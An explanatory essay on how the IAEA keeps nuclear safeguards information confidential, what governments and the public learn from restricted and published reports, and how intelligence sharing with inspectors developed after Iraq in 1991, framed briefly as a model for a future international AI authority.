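# Confidentiality of nuclear safeguards information and public transparency

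## What the nuclear inspectors may tell the public

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, accounting and analysis that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations, fuel plants and laboratories to weapons. The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna whose founding treaty, the Statute, took effect in 1957. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Its staff, the Secretariat, work under a Director General and may publish very little of what they learn about a country's nuclear industry, because the IAEA has promised the inspected states to keep it secret. Outsiders must therefore judge many of its findings without seeing the evidence. Proposals for an international authority over the most advanced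 AI often take the IAEA as their model, and such an authority would face the same difficulty.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. These agreements follow a model text, INFCIRC/153. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, based on a 1997 model, which gives inspectors more information and access.

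The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) lists what a state declares: its stock of nuclear material, each change in that stock, and the design of every facility that handles the material. Under the Additional Protocol, the state also declares research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make certain equipment such as centrifuge parts, mines, future plans, and exports. Inspectors then audit the records, weigh and sample the material, and wipe surfaces for particles that can reveal undeclared work. Analysts in Vienna add satellite images, trade data, scientific papers, and third-party information, which can include intelligence from other governments. In the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the Secretariat described third-party information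 as a very small part of its holdings and acknowledged that some of it had turned out not to be credible.

For each state, a group of Secretariat staff compares all this material and looks for inconsistencies. When the group finds one, it first asks the state about it. The Secretariat says most concerns raised by third-party information end at this step. The group's written evaluation goes to a division director, then to a departmental committee and a quality check. All these reviewers work inside the Department of Safeguards.

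If a serious question remains, the Director General reports it to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that decide whether a state is in breach. The state must have every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. If the Board finds a breach, Article XII.C of the Statute requires it to inform all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. This procedure has no separate step for informing the public, so people outside government learn only what the Director General or governments release, or what somebody leaks.

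### The secrecy clauses

The oldest rule is Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). It prohibits the Director General and the staff, as individuals, from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their duties. An exception for "their responsibilities to the Agency" lets them report to colleagues and superiors. The article does not define "confidential" or name anyone who could consent to a release.

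INFCIRC/66, the safeguards system of 1965, filled some of that gap. It was written for single plants and consignments rather than whole countries. Paragraph 13 lets a staff member pass a secret only to the Director General and to colleagues whom the Director General authorises. Paragraph 14 goes much further, since it covers any information that the IAEA obtains through safeguards, secret or not, and forbids the organisation to publish it or hand it to anyone, with three exceptions:

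- The Board, and staff who need it for their work, may receive specific information, as far as the IAEA's safeguards duties require.
- The IAEA may publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards if the Board so decides. The state has no veto.
- It may publish additional information if the Board so decides and all the states directly concerned agree.

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 repeats the general ban and the first exception almost word for word. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) prints the two texts one after the other. Under the later text, the IAEA can publish summarised information on nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. The third exception is gone. Read literally, the paragraph gives the IAEA no express power to publish a detailed figure, even with the state's consent. But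 the ban applies to the IAEA, so a government can publish a plant's inventory itself.

Under paragraph 9, the IAEA needs the state's consent to each inspector it designates, and it must arrange visits so as to protect industrial secrets and other confidential information. This gives the state some control over who sees its plants, although the Board can take up the matter if a state's repeated refusals impede inspections. Paragraph 8 also gives the state control over what information leaves the country. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum of information, and a state can require inspectors to study especially sensitive designs on its own premises. Those documents then stay in the country, normally at the plant under an IAEA seal, so the IAEA has no copy at its headquarters that it could release or lose.

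Article 15 of the Model Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to maintain "a stringent regime" against disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information, regardless of the agreement under which it obtained the information. The regime must include principles for handling such information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically. The article itself does not specify who may read a document or who may consent to its release.

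*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the argument that led to that division of labour through the drafting committee's records. The Secretariat's first two drafts had no article on confidentiality, and the third had a single sentence. In July 1996 Japan objected that the sentence promised a stringent regime without providing a mechanism, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention had an annex on confidentiality. Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. Spain wanted the text to spell out the IAEA's responsibility if it failed, and South Korea suggested an independent commission of a few states to police the rules. Brazil tried to use the difficulty of prosecuting former inspectors as a reason to give the IAEA less information.

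The Secretariat replied that practical measures would need constant updating and so did not belong in a treaty text. Its view largely prevailed, and the Secretariat and the Board still had to work out what should happen after a leak and who should act.

Governments were worried because they were about to give the IAEA much more information, not because of a scandal. Spain told the committee that the IAEA had never had a problem with confidentiality, and Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no violation of paragraph 5 when they wrote in 2010. All the Article 15 proposals recorded in the review were about preventing or punishing disclosure. Nobody seems to have asked for a minimum amount of information that the public should receive.

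### The internal regime

The Secretariat submitted its rules to the Board in February 1997 (GOV/2897). The Board "generally endorsed" them in March but asked for something stronger (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System*, 1997). A group of government experts discussed a supplement that November, and the Board adopted it as GOV/2959.

Iran's ambassador summarised both papers in a letter of complaint, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The summary comes from a government with a grievance, though it does cite paragraph numbers. According to the letter, the papers treat spreading information about peaceful nuclear energy as one of the IAEA's basic activities, and secrecy as a limit on it that safeguards require. They also say that a state may ask the IAEA to classify a particular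 document as safeguards confidential, and that the IAEA may then never declassify it without that state's consent. The letter also quotes the staff regulations, which require employees to keep silent even after they leave.

The IAEA's 2014 document describes how the agency protects safeguards information day to day. Staff can see this information only if their safeguards work requires it. The Department of Safeguards runs its own computer network, separate from the rest of the organisation's, and logs all activity on it. Classified papers are kept in safes inside secure offices. Everyone signs a confidentiality undertaking before seeing any information and again when they leave. Internal guidelines from the 1990s keep environmental samples anonymous throughout the analysis.

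Internal and external auditors test these arrangements against the IAEA's security policy and an international standard for information security. The audits are designed to check whether secret information is protected, not whether a given fact needed to be secret.

### Restricted reports and derestriction

Safeguards-confidential files stay within the Secretariat. The Director General uses them to write reports for governments, which are marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only" and may not be read by the press. These are what people usually mean by restricted reports. The markings give fairly weak protection. The website Arms Control Law posted the 2014 document, which carries both markings, and later posted the IAEA's annual safeguards report, *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020).

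Paragraph 5 mentions only the Board as a recipient outside the staff. In practice, the Secretariat distributes restricted reports through GovAtom, a website for all member states. Iran said in its letter that more than 1,000 people had access. It asked the IAEA to stamp reports on its programme "confidential" and send them only to Board members.

A restricted report officially becomes public when the Board derestricts it. Iran disputes the Board's right to do this alone. It argues that paragraph 5 permits the publication of summarised information only, and only with the state's agreement, whereas the Director General's reports on Iran have given quantities down to the gram and details of how facilities are built and run. The wording gives Iran a good argument about accounting and design data, but a much weaker one about a finding that a state has broken its agreement. The Statute requires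 the Board to report such a finding to the General Assembly, which could hardly keep it secret, and a veto would let the accused government suppress it. The text does not clearly distinguish such findings from other information, and the Board has gone on publishing. Reports can also become public through the Security Council, which receives some of them. Iran complained that the Council had released them before the Board had decided anything.

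### Why states want secrecy

The first worry about confidentiality was over industrial secrets. During the NPT negotiations in the 1960s, the advanced countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspection would become industrial espionage, and that the nuclear powers, whose own plants would be exempt, would gain from it. Goldschmidt, who chaired the Board when he wrote *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, says Japan and West Germany pressed the point hardest. In 1967 the United States and Britain responded by offering to open their own civil plants to inspectors and so run the same risk. The Soviet Union refused to do the same. Goldschmidt thought the gesture mainly psychological, and compared the two governments to a traveller who may choose which suitcase the customs officers open, since they could still decide which plants to exempt on security grounds.

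The worry shaped the 1970–71 negotiations on INFCIRC/153, which took 82 sessions. West Germany's representative, Ungerer (1971), in *Safeguards*, counted the limit on information, the duty of secrecy and the state's say over inspectors among the guarantees that mattered most to countries with large nuclear industries. He wrote that several countries might not have ratified the NPT without an agreed text. Secrecy was therefore one of the conditions for having inspections, which is probably still the best argument for it.

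Commercial confidentiality covers process designs, production volumes, capacity and customers. States have always bargained over how far it extends. In 1996 Brazil wanted to withhold both the annual output and the capacity of equipment factories, while Belgium objected only to giving the output. The final text asks for "the scale of operations". National regulators face the same trade-off. The NRC in the United States, for example, weighs a company's competitive position against the country's undertaking to cooperate with the IAEA. Commercial secrets at least have an owner who can agree to their release, and they lose value as technology ages.

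A state's consent is a poor test for releasing weapon-relevant know-how, such as centrifuge drawings or the details of a bomb design, because the information could help a third country whether or not the state objects. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol lets a state manage inspectors' access to prevent the spread of "proliferation sensitive information", and lists physical protection and commercial sensitivity as separate grounds. Under INFCIRC/153, a state that withdraws material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as a submarine reactor, must tell the IAEA the material's total quantity and composition, but the arrangement may not involve classified knowledge of the military activity.

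Physical security information includes the layout of a site, the position of a vault, the amount of material in it and the date of a shipment. Disclosing it could help someone carry out theft, sabotage or an armed attack. Some of this information is sensitive only for a while (a shipping date matters little once the shipment has arrived), but the floor plan of a working plant stays sensitive for decades.

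The remaining reason for confidentiality is state consent. The Statute requires the IAEA to respect states' sovereign rights, and paragraph 5 protects everything that inspectors learn, including facts with no commercial, military or security value. A plant's failure to balance its nuclear material accounts three years ago may be of no use to a competitor or a thief, but it stays secret because the government agreed to inspections on that condition and has no reason to agree to release something embarrassing. This reason is the broadest and the hardest to defend to an outsider, since it covers the information that would show whether inspections work.

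### One plant's uranium

Suppose a factory makes reactor fuel from uranium enriched to 4 percent. It begins the year with 100,000 kilograms, receives 40,000 and ships 38,000. Its books should show 102,000 kilograms, but at the annual stocktaking the operator measures 101,960. The difference is what accountants of nuclear material call material unaccounted for:

(opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock = 40 kilograms

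Some difference is normal, because no scale or chemical analysis is exact. What matters is whether 40 kilograms lies within the measurement error.

The operator sees all the data, down to individual containers. The national safeguards authority receives the accounts and sends them to the IAEA, where the inspectors and the evaluation group for that country can see them. Inspectors also take their own measurements at the plant. The IAEA sends the authority a statement of the results within 60 days of the inspection. A second statement, due within 60 days of the end of the month in which inspectors verified the stock, gives the IAEA's conclusion on the amount unaccounted for, with its margin of error. The IAEA does not send either statement to the operator, but the authority may pass them on.

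Even the inspected state does not see the full reasoning. In the 1997 negotiations over similar statements under the Additional Protocol, Argentina asked the IAEA to supply the analysis behind its conclusions. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Secretariat answered that it reported detailed results only when a discrepancy or some other problem had arisen. Argentina's proposal was not included in the text.

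In an ordinary year, the inspectors do not give the 40-kilogram figure to the Board or the public. The Board gets an annual report that summarises results across states. The Director General is likely to show the Board the plant's own figures, in a restricted report, only if the inspectors cannot resolve a problem.

For the public, the IAEA's guidance reproduces a standard clause on what the organisation may publish: the approximate total amount and type of nuclear material in the country, and a list of the facilities that hold it, possibly with names and locations. In Iran's case the clause gives the amounts in "effective kilograms", a unit that weights material by its usefulness for weapons. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the formula is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The factory's stock comes to

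101,960 × 0.04² ≈ 163 effective kilograms

A reader could not work out the factory's stock from that figure. About 4,200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent would give the same number, and it is also classed as low-enriched uranium, although it is far closer to weapons grade. The missing 40 kilograms amount to 0.06 effective kilograms, too little to change the rounded figure. If the country has other plants, the total also includes their stocks. A citizen can learn that the factory exists and roughly how much the country holds, but not whether the factory's material accounts balanced or whether the inspectors agreed with them.

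### Accountable to whom

Someone is accountable to a forum when they have to tell it what they have done, and it can question them and impose consequences. The forum may be a group of governments, a legislature or the public, and an organisation can be far more accountable to one than to another.

The IAEA has all three towards its member states. The Director General reports to the Board and, under the Statute, is subject to its control. The Board appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, which also approves the budget. An inspected state can bring a dispute over its agreement to the Board, and can take most disputes to arbitration. Member states' questioning can be quite thorough. In September 2013, governments were uneasy about a new way of planning inspections country by country. The Secretariat held six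 technical meetings with them between January and July 2014, then wrote them a supplementary report of some 60 pages. That report is the 2014 document that describes the secrecy regime.

The public gets a little information from the Secretariat, but citizens have no right to question it and no vote on its leadership. They have to go through their own government, which can read the restricted reports but may not have a seat on the Board, and may have its own reasons for not asking a question. The Secretariat posted its presentations from the 2014 meetings on GovAtom, where only people with a member state's login could open them.

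## The annual safeguards report and its short public version

Every year the Secretariat sends the Board the Safeguards Implementation Report, the fullest account of safeguards that member states regularly receive. At its June meeting the Board takes note of the report and authorises the IAEA to publish two parts of it. The Safeguards Statement gives a couple of pages of conclusions about whether states kept their nuclear material in peaceful use, and a longer section provides background and a summary. The rest stays restricted. The Board follows this procedure whether or not anyone suspects a country of cheating, so it is a fair guide to what the public learns in an ordinary year.

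### The two versions for 2019

The full IAEA report for 2019 runs to more than 90 pages. The Secretariat asked the Board to release the first 21.

Those pages contain the conclusions, which vary in scope. If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the Secretariat has finished evaluating the country without finding any sign of undeclared work, it concludes that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA calls this the broader conclusion. For most other states, it draws a narrower one that covers only the material they have declared. For 2019, 69 states got the broader conclusion and 106 got the narrower one. Of those 106, 62 had the protocol but had not qualified for the broader conclusion, and 44 had no protocol. Libya lost the broader conclusion that year because inspectors could not verify its statements about material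 at one location.

The narrower conclusion means less than a casual reader might think. Syria received it for 2019, although the IAEA still thought it very likely that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour had been a reactor that Syria should have declared. Brazil, which enriches uranium, and Nauru, a Pacific island, received the same wording. Nauru had an old-style small quantities protocol, an arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material that suspends most of the inspection rules, including the IAEA's right to make ad hoc inspections. The IAEA had spent about €3.8 million on safeguards in Brazil and €42,000 on Nauru, but only governments could read those figures.

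The table compares the parts meant for release with the rest of the 2019 report.

| Subject | Published parts | Only in the full report |
|---|---|---|
| Access to plants | Some states have problems providing access | Three states kept inspectors out of areas inside declared plants; five others failed to provide timely access or support |
| Material accounts | Some national accounting systems have technical weaknesses | Measurements in 21 accounting areas showed bias, poor quality or bad bookkeeping |
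| Admission of inspectors | No figures | About a fifth of states restricted or delayed their acceptance of inspectors; visa problems arose in about a tenth |
| Answers to questions | Some states cause problems over cooperation | The IAEA had to make an extra effort to get answers or support from 21 states |
| Cost | A regular budget of €142.9 million | Estimates by state, from €26,000 for Nepal to €20.3 million for Japan |
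| Inspections | World totals | Each state's plants, inspections and days of work, such as 279 inspections in Japan |

In both versions the Secretariat wrote that none of these problems gave rise to a proliferation concern, but only governments could see how much trouble the inspectors had faced before the Secretariat reached that judgement. In the 21 accounting areas, for example, the amounts of material unaccounted for, or related statistics, were too large or too consistently skewed to be due to chance. If the fuel factory with the missing 40 kilograms were one of the 21, a citizen would learn that some countries have weak accounting systems, while a foreign government would learn that 21 areas had a problem but not that this factory was among them.

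The Secretariat did not name the three states that had kept inspectors out, even in the full version. It wrote that the restrictions had prevented it from verifying that the plants held no undeclared material, and that it had resolved one of the three cases during the year. So a seat on the Board gives a government little more evidence on a question like this.

Some of the information the public can no longer see is plainly sensitive, or could become sensitive when combined with other data. It is harder to justify keeping the annual cost of safeguards in Belgium secret, and the most likely reason for withholding it is the need for state consent.

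### The leak of June 2013

The Board's meeting opened on 3 June 2013. Within a day somebody had leaked the full report for 2012 to news agency reporters, and Bloomberg and Reuters published stories on 5 and 7 June. The most quoted sentence concerned 71 states that had not given the IAEA timely answers to its requests for information or clarification.

The leak also revealed which states were behind some of the difficulties. Pierre Goldschmidt (2013), in *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, singled out four states without an Additional Protocol for late accounting reports. (He had run the IAEA's safeguards department, and is not the Goldschmidt who chaired the Board.) More than 180 of Brazil's reports (18 percent) had arrived over forty days late, as had 20 from Egypt (4 percent), 16 from Thailand (81 percent) and both of the reports due from Syria.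 Among the states with the protocol, 22 had sent none of the declarations it required for the year, and 16 of those had never sent even their first.

The percentages are a poor guide to danger, since Syria's 100 percent is two documents, while Brazil, at 18 percent, files about a thousand a year. Goldschmidt worried less about lateness than about the several states that had delayed or refused access, or had limited or forbidden environmental sampling, because inspectors had met that kind of obstruction in every recent case of a state later found in breach: North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. The Secretariat had not identified the states responsible. He wanted it to name any state that had obstructed inspectors deliberately and without good reason. If a state's problems might point to undeclared material or activities, he thought the published part could perhaps name it too.

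On Twitter, people treated the story as one of hypocrisy. They wrote that nearly half the world's countries were not complying, and that inspectors had spent 1,356 days in Iran and only 180 in France even though Iran had filed everything on time. Hibbs (2013), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, replied in *Safeguards in the Spotlight* that most of the discussion had confused two parts of the report. The Statement gives the IAEA's conclusions about whether states complied. The rest is a performance evaluation, in which the Secretariat records how smoothly the system worked, including its own part in it. Hibbs admitted that his own remark to Reuters had added to the confusion.

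By his reading, nearly all of the 71 were developing countries with very few declared nuclear activities, and none had an advanced fuel cycle. Monaco and Uruguay had missed many deadlines, and Denmark, Ireland and China had missed some. He attributed the missed deadlines to governments that did not understand their obligations, gave them low priority or lacked the staff, and he did not infer that any of them was cheating. The comparison with France also fails because France is a nuclear-weapon state under a voluntary agreement, so the IAEA inspects only the plants it selects from a list that France provides.

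Hibbs was right about the tweets, but the performance section still matters despite the distinction he drew. He wrote in the same article that the credibility of the IAEA's conclusions depends on how well states report and how well the Secretariat verifies. The public normally does not get this information. His explanation also accounts for late paperwork much better than it accounts for a refusal to let inspectors take a sample. The states that refused were not named in the leaked report, so readers could not tell whether they were disorganised or hiding something.

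### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

Judging inspectors' performance requires knowing what they are trying to achieve. The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

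The fuel factory's stock of 101,960 kilograms at 4 percent enrichment therefore comes to

101,960 × 0.04 ÷ 75 ≈ 54 significant quantities

and the missing 40 kilograms to about 0.02. On its own, that shortfall is far too small to matter for a weapon.

A timeliness goal sets how quickly inspectors should be able to detect a diversion. It depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon component. The traditional periods are one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

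Heinonen (2017), a former head of the safeguards department, explained in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* how the Secretariat used to turn these measures into a score for each plant. A plant's quantity goal covered the work needed to conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity over the accounting period, usually a year. The Secretariat counted the goal as fully attained if inspectors had met all the criteria for every type of material at the plant, and as partially attained if they had met only those covering the most likely ways of diverting it. The timeliness goal covered the periodic checks needed to rule out an abrupt diversion. Partial attainment of this goal required, among other things, checks in more than 70 percent of the intervals.

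The report for 2000 gave governments the results by type of plant. Inspectors had fully met the quantity goal at 158 of 182 power reactors, 6 of 9 enrichment plants and 3 of 4 reprocessing plants. They had met the timeliness goal at 8 of the 9 enrichment plants. The report gave separate results for material that can be used in a bomb without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. The Secretariat also analysed the reason for each failure, without identifying the plant or the country.

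By the report for 2010, the two goals had merged into a single count of plants where inspectors had met their objectives, with no separate results for bomb-usable material. The report for 2015 gave governments no results. It listed 249 inspections, taking 1,707 person-days, at 11 enrichment plants in states without an Additional Protocol, but did not say whether the inspections had achieved their purpose. The corresponding tables for 2019 also omit this.

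Heinonen argued that this had weakened the connection between the inspectors' results and the Statement. The IAEA's internal guidelines still set minimum quantity and timeliness goals for plants and states, so the Secretariat could presumably report whether it met them. He wanted the results back in the report, within the limits of confidentiality. Without those results, a member state can read about the problems and the conclusion, but it cannot see where inspectors fell short of the goals or work out how the Secretariat still reached a clean conclusion.

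Heinonen pointed out that a missed goal is not evidence of diversion, since a camera may have failed or an inspector's visa may have come late. The 2013 tweets suggest how the public would receive a table of missed goals. But his proposal was mainly about a restricted report, read by governments with their own nuclear experts. The tables for 2000 had given those governments the scores without exposing any plant. The change would benefit the public only if the Board also released the scores.

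### Inspections tailored to each state

According to Heinonen, the scores disappeared partly because the IAEA changed how it plans inspections. It used to work mainly from the Safeguards Criteria, a standard set of activities for each type of plant, so that similar plants in different countries got similar treatment. Under the state-level concept, the Secretariat considers a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole and plans its work there based on that.

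The IAEA starts from objectives that are the same for every state with the same type of agreement. Under a comprehensive agreement, these are to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Analysts then work out how the particular state could obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long steps such as building a secret plant would take. From this they set technical objectives and choose the inspections, samples and satellite images to meet them. They also consider factors such as the state's technical capabilities, the quality of its national accounting system, the IAEA's experience in the country, and how well the state cooperates.

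This approach lets inspectors spend less time on routine visits to harmless plants, but two countries with the same plants may get different numbers of inspections for reasons set out in an internal document. Russia led the governments that demanded an explanation. It wanted to know how the Secretariat would reach its conclusions without a common checklist, and feared that political judgements and intelligence from Western governments would decide which countries got closer scrutiny. "Cooperation" is an especially awkward factor because a government that insists on its legal rights can look uncooperative.

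The Secretariat responded in the 2014 supplementary document, assuring governments that the concept created no new rights or obligations for states or the IAEA and did not reinterpret existing ones. The IAEA would use uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. Checking material accounts in the field would remain the core of safeguards work, with most effort going to the sensitive stages of the fuel cycle, and the Secretariat would consult each state when drawing up that state's approach. It also argued that the change would let inspectors pursue technical objectives "instead of mechanistically carrying out safeguards activities."

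This addresses the legal worry fairly well but does less for the worry about fairness. A government can check that procedures are uniform only by comparing how the Secretariat applied them to several countries, and it cannot see the plans for the others. The Secretariat relies on internal review instead. According to the IAEA, departmental teams reviewed the evaluations of five states and 21 annual inspection plans in 2019. By then the Secretariat had tailored approaches for 131 states with comprehensive agreements, up from 53 in 2014. These states held 97 percent of the material under safeguards in all countries with such agreements.

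The IAEA has good reason to keep its safeguards plans confidential. An analysis of the routes to a bomb and the inspectors' priorities would show a government that wanted to cheat which route the IAEA considered least likely and watched least. It would also help that government to know how large a discrepancy would trigger questions, or when a visit was due, since short-notice inspections are pointless if the plant's operator can predict them.

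That reason applies to future plans and the methods behind them, but much less to past results added up over many plants. Some caution still makes sense for those results. The 2000 figures covered only nine enrichment plants, so a well-informed reader might have guessed where inspectors had failed and could have exploited the weakness if it still existed. Grouping more plants together or delaying publication by a few years would remove most of that risk, and governments could still learn whether inspectors generally met their goals.

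### The report for 2025

The latest report went to the Board in June 2026, and the split between public and restricted parts appears unchanged. The IAEA had published the Statement and background for 2024. In a speech to the Board on 9 June, *Agenda item 5(c)* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026), Australia asked for the release of the Statement, background and summary for 2025, but not the rest of the report.

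By then, governments had begun to disclose the main results publicly in their own speeches. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reported that 75 states had received the broader conclusion and that 63 states with an Additional Protocol had not yet received it. Ukraine did not receive it because the war kept inspectors from verifying some material, though they found nothing that raised a proliferation concern.

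The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion for states that keep the old small quantities protocol, as Nauru did in 2019. It cited the limits on verification in these states and the long time since the Board approved a stricter text in 2005. Readers of the Statement can now tell these states apart from those where inspectors have been able to check something.

Outsiders can also learn how much work the inspectors do. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, took almost 1,000 samples, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and checked over 24,000 seals. Like the tables Heinonen complained about, these totals measure effort and don't show how often the inspectors met their goals.

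The Secretariat could draw no conclusion for 2025 about declared material at several Iranian plants. The IAEA (2026) explained that inspectors had no access to the plants hit in the attacks of June 2025. The Director General's separate reports on Iran give the details. The Secretariat does not write such reports about states that have done no more than close part of a plant to inspectors or refuse a sample, so other governments and the public usually have to guess which states those are.

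## Iraq, 1991 to 1999: inspectors begin to use secret intelligence

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and through the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material and found nothing missing. The ceasefire terms after the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors much wider access, and within months they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre they had been visiting all along, in buildings that held no declared material.

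The inspectors had followed the rules of the time, under which they in practice visited only places that a state chose to declare. Inspectors cannot find an undeclared factory by balancing the accounts of a declared one, like the factory with the missing 40 kilograms.

American intelligence had noticed signs of a revived Iraqi weapons programme in 1985 and was warning policymakers by 1988, according to *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson. Some of the intelligence came from companies that sold Iraq equipment. In late 1989 several agencies concluded in an assessment that Iraq was aggressively pursuing the bomb. American officials did not raise the matter with Iraq or mention it in public.

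After the discovery, the IAEA's Director General said that the agency needed "more teeth". It gained some stronger powers in the Additional Protocol of 1997. The IAEA also began to accept intelligence from governments. In February 1993 the Secretariat showed the Board American satellite photographs of a site in North Korea where it suspected undeclared nuclear waste. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) describes the years since 1991 as a slow revolution in which the IAEA came to rely less exclusively on its own inspections and more on information from others. Most of that information is public, but the secret part is much harder to handle.

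### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), use the concept of sensitive information to explain why a government that knows about a violation might keep quiet. They define it as private information whose wide release would let others change their behaviour in ways that harm whoever released it. They concentrate on intelligence and companies' commercial data, but only intelligence matters much here.

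Releasing intelligence can bring an "incrimination benefit". If a government can prove that a rival has broken the rules, it can rally other states to punish the rival or press it to stop. But it also has an "adaptation cost", because the target learns how it was caught. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany published drone photographs of mass graves, which allowed Serbian leaders to go back and scatter the evidence.

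During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba won support for President Kennedy and discredited Soviet assurances. But a CIA memorandum of March 1963, quoted by Carnegie and Carson, said that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future."

A government faces a disclosure dilemma only when publishing intelligence would both help and harm it. A government with evidence against its own ally has little reason to publish, so it stays silent. If the target already knows that a satellite is watching, or cannot afford to move its plant underground, the government can simply publish.

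An obvious way out is to publish the conclusion and leave out anything that would give away the source. Intelligence officers call this scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson think it often fails, for two reasons:

- The details that would expose the source are often the ones that make the evidence useful. An inspector who hears only that a country has a secret enrichment plant has nothing to check. The inspector needs a location, a date or the name of a supplier.
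- The government making the accusation usually has a stake in the outcome. Other governments know this, and without the details they can't tell whether it is manipulating them.

Sharing the full evidence only with close allies doesn't help much either. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence, but it may also need the support of countries such as Ghana and Estonia to win a vote on the IAEA's Board.

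Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international organisation that can keep secrets. A government gives the sensitive material to a few vetted officials, who store it securely. The organisation's experts then test it against everything else they know, including evidence from other governments. The organisation publishes its conclusions but not the sensitive details. For this to work, governments must believe that the organisation can protect information and that its experts are competent and reasonably unbiased.

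The protection doesn't have to be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that his organisation's members expected a few states with skilled hackers to get into some of its systems, but continued to use those systems because they kept out nearly everyone else. A government shares information when the benefit outweighs the harm, so reducing the harm is enough to bring out some information that would otherwise stay hidden.

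Secret intelligence is most useful to outsiders when inspectors treat it only as a tip. A government tells the inspectors where to look, they visit the place and take samples, and their own findings become the evidence. The organisation can then report what it found without revealing which government gave the tip. This works only if the inspectors have a right of access and the inspected country lets them in.

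If inspectors cannot replace the tip with evidence of their own, the organisation's published conclusion also has a scrubbing problem. It leaves out the underlying details, so the public has to trust the organisation instead of the accusing government. That is probably an improvement, since the IAEA has less of a stake in the result than the United States does. But Carnegie and Carson concede that even member states must make "a leap of faith" when experts judge evidence the members cannot see.

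The experts may not see all of the intelligence either, although in the theory the organisation receives the details that other governments can't have. According to Hibbs, a government that gives the IAEA photographs of a suspicious site will degrade them first, which makes it harder to establish that they are genuine.

### Testing the theory on the IAEA

Carnegie and Carson (2020) tested the theory in *Nuclear Proliferation*, the book's chapter on the IAEA, using new data on when governments had passed intelligence to the agency. They compared the periods before and after the agency strengthened its protection of such material, across every country they counted as a proliferation case. They found that better protection led to more intelligence sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

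The finding on sharing is plausible, but the comparison rests on fewer countries than it first appears. By Carnegie and Carson's dates, eight of their fourteen cases were over by the end of 1991: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, India, Iraq, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan. The other six are Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria. Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so the IAEA had no general right to look for secret plants there. That leaves four countries as evidence of how a stronger IAEA used intelligence, and all four were on bad terms with the United States.

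This fits the theory, which predicts that governments will share most about their rivals. It also fits the simpler idea that the United States became keener to expose these particular governments. The most informative comparisons are probably within Iran, Libya and North Korea, whose cases fall on both sides of 1991, but a good deal else changed in those years:

- The Cold War ended, which made it easier for the United States to assemble a coalition against a violator. Carnegie and Carson themselves think this made room for the reforms at the IAEA, so a single event may have produced both the better protection and the greater willingness to share.
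- The discovery in Iraq gave governments a fresh reason to pass on what they knew, and gave inspectors a fresh reason to listen.
- The IAEA gained new powers and techniques, including wider access under the Additional Protocol and the analysis of particles from surfaces. There is little point in giving a secret to an organisation that cannot act on it.
- Companies began selling detailed satellite images, and the IAEA hired people to interpret them. It could now check some tips for itself. And once anyone could buy such pictures, a government gave away less by showing its own.

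Carnegie and Carson try to control for other influences, but the small number of countries limits how well anyone can isolate the effect of secure storage. Their claim that protecting intelligence helps governments share it is better supported than their claim that protection itself reduced the number of secret plants.

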